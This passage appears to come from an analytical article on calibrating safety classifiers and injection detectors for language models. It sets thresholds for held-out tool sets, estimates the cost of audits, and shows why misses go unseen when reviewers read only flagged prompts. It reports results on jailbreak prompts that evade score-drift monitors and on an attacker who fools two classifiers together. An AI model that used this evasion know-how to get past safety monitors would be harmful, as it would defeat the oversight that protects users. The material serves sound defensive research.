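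To test the thresholds on unfamiliar software, the researchers held out each of four sets of tools (banking, office work, Slack and travel) in turn, calibrating the thresholds on the other three and testing them on the fourth. Doing this with six language models gave 24 conditions. All of them used a 2% budget for target fields and no recalibration.

| Method | Conditions within budget | Highest violation rate | Benign fields blocked or changed |
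|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal threshold for each role | 24 of 24 | 1.5% | 42.2% |
| Fixed threshold for each role | 19 of 24 | 3.8% | 33.0% |
| One fixed threshold | 14 of 24 | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| One conformal threshold | 12 of 24 | 5.0% | 38.6% |

The most reliable method also interfered with the most benign fields, so some of its success comes from caution. Caution can't explain all of it, because the single conformal threshold interfered with nearly as many benign fields but stayed within budget half as often. None of these results is a guarantee, since the new tools were not exchangeable with the old ones.

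Like the limit on phone agents' actions, this budget is easier to meet when attacks are rare. In these tests, attacks affected 85% to 94% of target fields. The paper's remedy is to calibrate only on attacked fields, which caps the miss rate however common attacks are.

The paper also proposes that the operator score recent requests, estimate the total variation distance between their scores and the old ones, and recalibrate when that distance approaches the level at which the old threshold would exceed its budget. In a test that gradually added noise to the detector, the fixed thresholds for each role exceeded the 2% budget at a distance of about 0.41. However, the correlation between distance and violation rate was only 0.10, so the distance was a poor guide to whether a particular threshold had failed.

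Recalibrating restores the guarantee only if the operator has labels from the new traffic, and it can't restore a detector's accuracy. When attackers stopped leaving the exact text of their instructions in the fields, one version of the detector became worse than guessing. Recalibration kept violations at 0.04%, but the filter then interfered with 84% of benign fields.

### Finding the misses that nobody reviews

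Most of these remedies need labels from new traffic, and operators mostly label what the filter has flagged. Those labels are enough to monitor the FPR. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 8,000 benign prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting that the FPR has doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%. Reviewers need to read only the flagged ones, about 8 at the old rate and 16 at the new one.

Reviewing only flagged prompts can't show how many harmful prompts the filter misses. If a new jailbreak gets low scores, reviewers never see it and it never enters the calibration set, so the filter will appear to be working well at every later recalibration.

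The direct solution is to audit randomly chosen prompts, including those that got past the filter. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, finding 100 harmful prompts means auditing about a million. At 30 seconds each, that is more than 8,000 hours of reading. If 23 of the 100 had got past the filter, the true miss rate could still be from about 15% to 32%.

Auditors can save time by concentrating on scores just below the threshold. In the running example with a threshold of 2.27, about 90% of the missed attacks score between 1 and 2.27, but only 15% of benign prompts do. Auditors would find one miss in about 7,000 prompts in that range, compared with one in 43,000 among all unflagged prompts. But attacks that fool the classifier completely score even lower, so some of the audit must stay random. Skalse and colleagues prove that, against the worst possible sequence of prompts, choosing adaptively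 which ones to label can't improve on their guarantees for labeling at random at a fixed rate.

Automatic alarms can't replace audits. Leong tested a monitor that compares recent scores with old ones, and it raised an alarm in every test where a stream of harmless prompts suddenly became mostly harmful. In a simulation where only some of the prompts changed, the change had to affect 20% of traffic before this monitor detected it at least 80% of the time. For a method that adds up small deviations, the level was 4%. If misuse rose a hundredfold from 1 in 10,000, it would still be only 1% of traffic, which is below both levels. The first monitor's false alarm rate also rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when harmless prompts came from a wider range of sources.

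Successful attacks may not change the scores noticeably. Leong streamed 22 prompts written to fool one classifier, and the classifier's monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs because most of the prompts scored like harmless ones. A second classifier, Llama Guard, flagged 37 of 49 attacks that the first had scored as safe. Auditors could therefore start with prompts on which two classifiers disagree, although an attacker who knows about both can try to fool them together. When Leong simulated such an attacker with full access to two closely related classifiers, both scored 11 of 20 harmful prompts as safe.
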